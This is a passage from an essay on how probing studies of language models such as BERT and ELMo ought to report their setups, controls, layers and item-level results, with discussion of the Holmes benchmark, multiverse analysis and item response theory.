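| Labels | financial institution (433), riverside (22) | Another dataset labels most uses of "bank" as "location" |
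| Context | one Wikipedia sentence | Adding context raised median selectivity by 0.112 across 58 features |
| Word pieces | average | The average beat the last piece on four similarity datasets |
| Layers | sum of the last four; scores for each layer attached* | Averaging different layers lowered a correlation from 0.561 to 0.218 |
| Corrections to the vectors | none* | One dimension supplied 88% of the average cosine in BERT's layer 11 |
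| Classifier | nearest average | Two probes on the same ELMo layer scored 89.0% and 92.3% |
| Training sentences | 1,061 financial, 46 riverside | The best ELMo layer changed with the number of examples |
| Metric | micro-F1 99.6; macro-F1 about 97.6 | A rule that ignores the sentence scores 95.2 and 48.8 |
| Baseline and control | always "financial": 95.2 and 48.8; shuffled labels: mean and spread* | A partly random ELMo scored 95.7% where the trained one scored 97.8% |
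| Setups tried | three ranges of layers, compared on separate data* | One team's score rose from 0.345 to 0.489 as it tried other setups |
| Results per item | the sense assigned to each sentence* | Two models can differ by a single sentence |

The macro-F1 is calculated from the two errors that BERT-Base made. Whichever senses they affect, it lies between 97.5 and 97.7.

The control shuffles the labels among the training sentences, because Hewitt and Liang's version doesn't work with a single target word. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows how to report such a control. For one nested-bracket task, it gives the accuracy expected without any information from the model (24.23%) and the range of the control scores (24.15% to 24.32%), based on ten shuffles and three model seeds. If a study reports only the difference between the real and control scores, readers can't tell whether the control was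 near its expected value or far below it.

The record should also name the kind of control. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared random-label controls with random-direction controls and found that they differed more in spread than in average. The same real score could therefore look exceptional against one control and ordinary against the other.

Studies should report scores for every layer because the best layer can be unstable. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the largest difference across layers can be significant even when the layer where it appears isn't reliable. In the same study, a baseline probe based on the prompt did nearly as well as the probe on the model's internal states, which is another reason to report a baseline.

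*Excess Separability* (2026) shows that a paper can state most of these details in a few lines. It specifies the layer, the extraction point, the probe and its penalty, and repeats the data split with five seeds. It also says that the vectors are standardised using means and standard deviations from the training data only.

Khatri's results suggest that reporting numerical precision and batch size can be optional when a study probes fixed sentences, but not when it probes text that the model generates. A study that scores outputs would report the prompt, the scoring rule, which part of the text is scored and any correction for length, in place of the fields from word pieces to training sentences.

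Completing the record doesn't make two scores comparable, but it shows where the setups differ and so which experiment is still needed.

### Should there be a single standard?

A single standard would settle many arbitrary choices the same way for everyone. This is useful even if some of the choices are poor, because one experiment can then show how much a poor choice affects all the published scores. When every study makes its own choices, researchers have to investigate each gap between studies separately.

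People may stop noticing that some of a shared benchmark's choices were arbitrary. The last-layer rule in Holmes, for example, probably favours encoders. A fixed learning rate and dropout could also suit some vector widths better than others, although nobody seems to have tested this for Holmes.

Testing more layers need not take long. One pass through a model computes all its layers, so only the time spent training the probes would grow. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, so at two days per layer, probing them all would take 160 days on one processor. If FlashHolmes saves the same share of time on probing as it does overall, it would take about 80 × 2 × 0.03 = 4.8 days, less than the eight days the full benchmark takes for one layer.

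When everyone uses the same benchmark, disagreements between methods can also go unnoticed. Holmes includes the BLiMP sentences but uses a trained probe to classify each one as acceptable or not. Waldis and colleagues compared the resulting model ranking with HELM's on the same tasks and found a Kendall correlation of 0.05, which means almost no agreement.

Holmes concludes that prompting is unreliable, because most of the HELM results were below chance. This is questionable because HELM, by its own description, scores BLiMP by log probability, not by the model's replies. Holmes has a weakness here too, since a classifier that only counted words was nearly perfect on most of BLiMP's semantic tasks. A low correlation between the two sets of results therefore doesn't show which method is wrong.

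Some studies also need their own rules. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) sets four requirements for probes that are supposed to add something to a model's visible outputs. One is to state exactly what those outputs already contain, which is essential for such a probe but irrelevant to the record for "bank".

The best arrangement is probably a shared minimum with some required variation in measurement. A version of Holmes could, for instance, require scores from the last layer and from the best layer, with the best layer chosen on separate data, and add string probabilities wherever the dataset consists of minimal pairs.

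### Reporting the range over many setups

Researchers can also run many reasonable setups and report all the results, which social scientists call a multiverse analysis. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares 1,488 setups for testing models with two billion parameters. The setups differ in the metric, the correction for length or chance, and the way of combining prompts and tasks. The paper ranks them by three measures of quality to recommend good ones, so comparing many setups can also help researchers choose a standard.

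The amount of computation needed depends on which choices vary. The 144 setups for "bank" in the first section all use one model and one dataset. Only changing the context requires running the model again, and researchers can calculate the other variations from stored vectors, so all 144 setups need two passes over the sentences. Fine-tuning takes much more computation and is less reliable. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned language model failed completely in 36 cases of its multiverse analysis, and that such problems are much more common than the literature suggests.

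This approach is most useful for claims that one model is better than another or that a property is located at a certain layer, because these claims depend most on the setup. It adds less to a well-controlled finding that a model encodes a property, but more to a negative finding, because a property is more likely to be absent if no reasonable setup detects it.

When researchers compare two models, the range of the differences between their scores is more informative than the range of each model's scores. Suppose model A scores between 70 and 90 across setups and model B between 65 and 85. The ranges overlap, but A could still be five points ahead in every setup. Researchers also need to justify their choice of setups, because a single unreasonable one can widen the range as much as a real weakness in the finding.

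### Releasing results for each item

A file with a model's answer to every test item lets others recalculate the metric, remove faulty items and compare two models on the same sentences. Such a file is easy to produce, and the main obstacles to sharing it are licences, which restrict 18 of the datasets in Holmes, and the risk that published test items end up in the training data of later models. Researchers can reduce both problems by publishing digital fingerprints of the sentences instead of the text.

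Item results mainly help with claims that one model is better than another, but they make it easy to run too many comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that four models form six pairs. If the models are equally good and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false difference is up to

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

if the tests are independent, and about 19% in the study's simulation. The 59 models in Holmes form 1,711 pairs, so about 86 of them would appear to differ by chance alone. Anyone who searches such a table for significant gaps needs a stricter threshold.

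A list of answers doesn't show how the model would have scored with another layer or probe. Researchers would have to release the vectors for others to test that. For Qwen3-32B, storing one vector per layer for "bank" in all 455 test sentences takes about 300 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Storing them for each of the 70 million tokens in Holmes would take about 46 terabytes, so releasing vectors is realistic for a small study of word meaning but not for a whole benchmark.

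### Pooling studies statistically

Pooling needs no new model runs, but it takes a lot of manual work. Graichen and colleagues recorded 32 variables for each of 337 articles and filled in 28 of them by hand, more than 9,000 entries in total. Their regression is suited to broad claims about groups of models or phenomena, but less suited to comparing two particular models, which may never have appeared in the same study.

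With results for individual items, researchers can use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, it gives every model an ability θ and every item a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%. Batzner and colleagues applied this approach to three datasets in their database. They fitted each dataset separately, so an item's estimated difficulty depends on which models were tested on that dataset. Putting different datasets on one scale would require shared models or items.

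Neither method can correct for a setup that affects some models more than others, as the Harness did, unless the data include that setup. Claims about layers are even harder to pool, because reviewers first need to know the layer, the extraction method and the number of layers in each model. If studies recorded these in separate fields, reviewers could estimate their effects directly with a regression.
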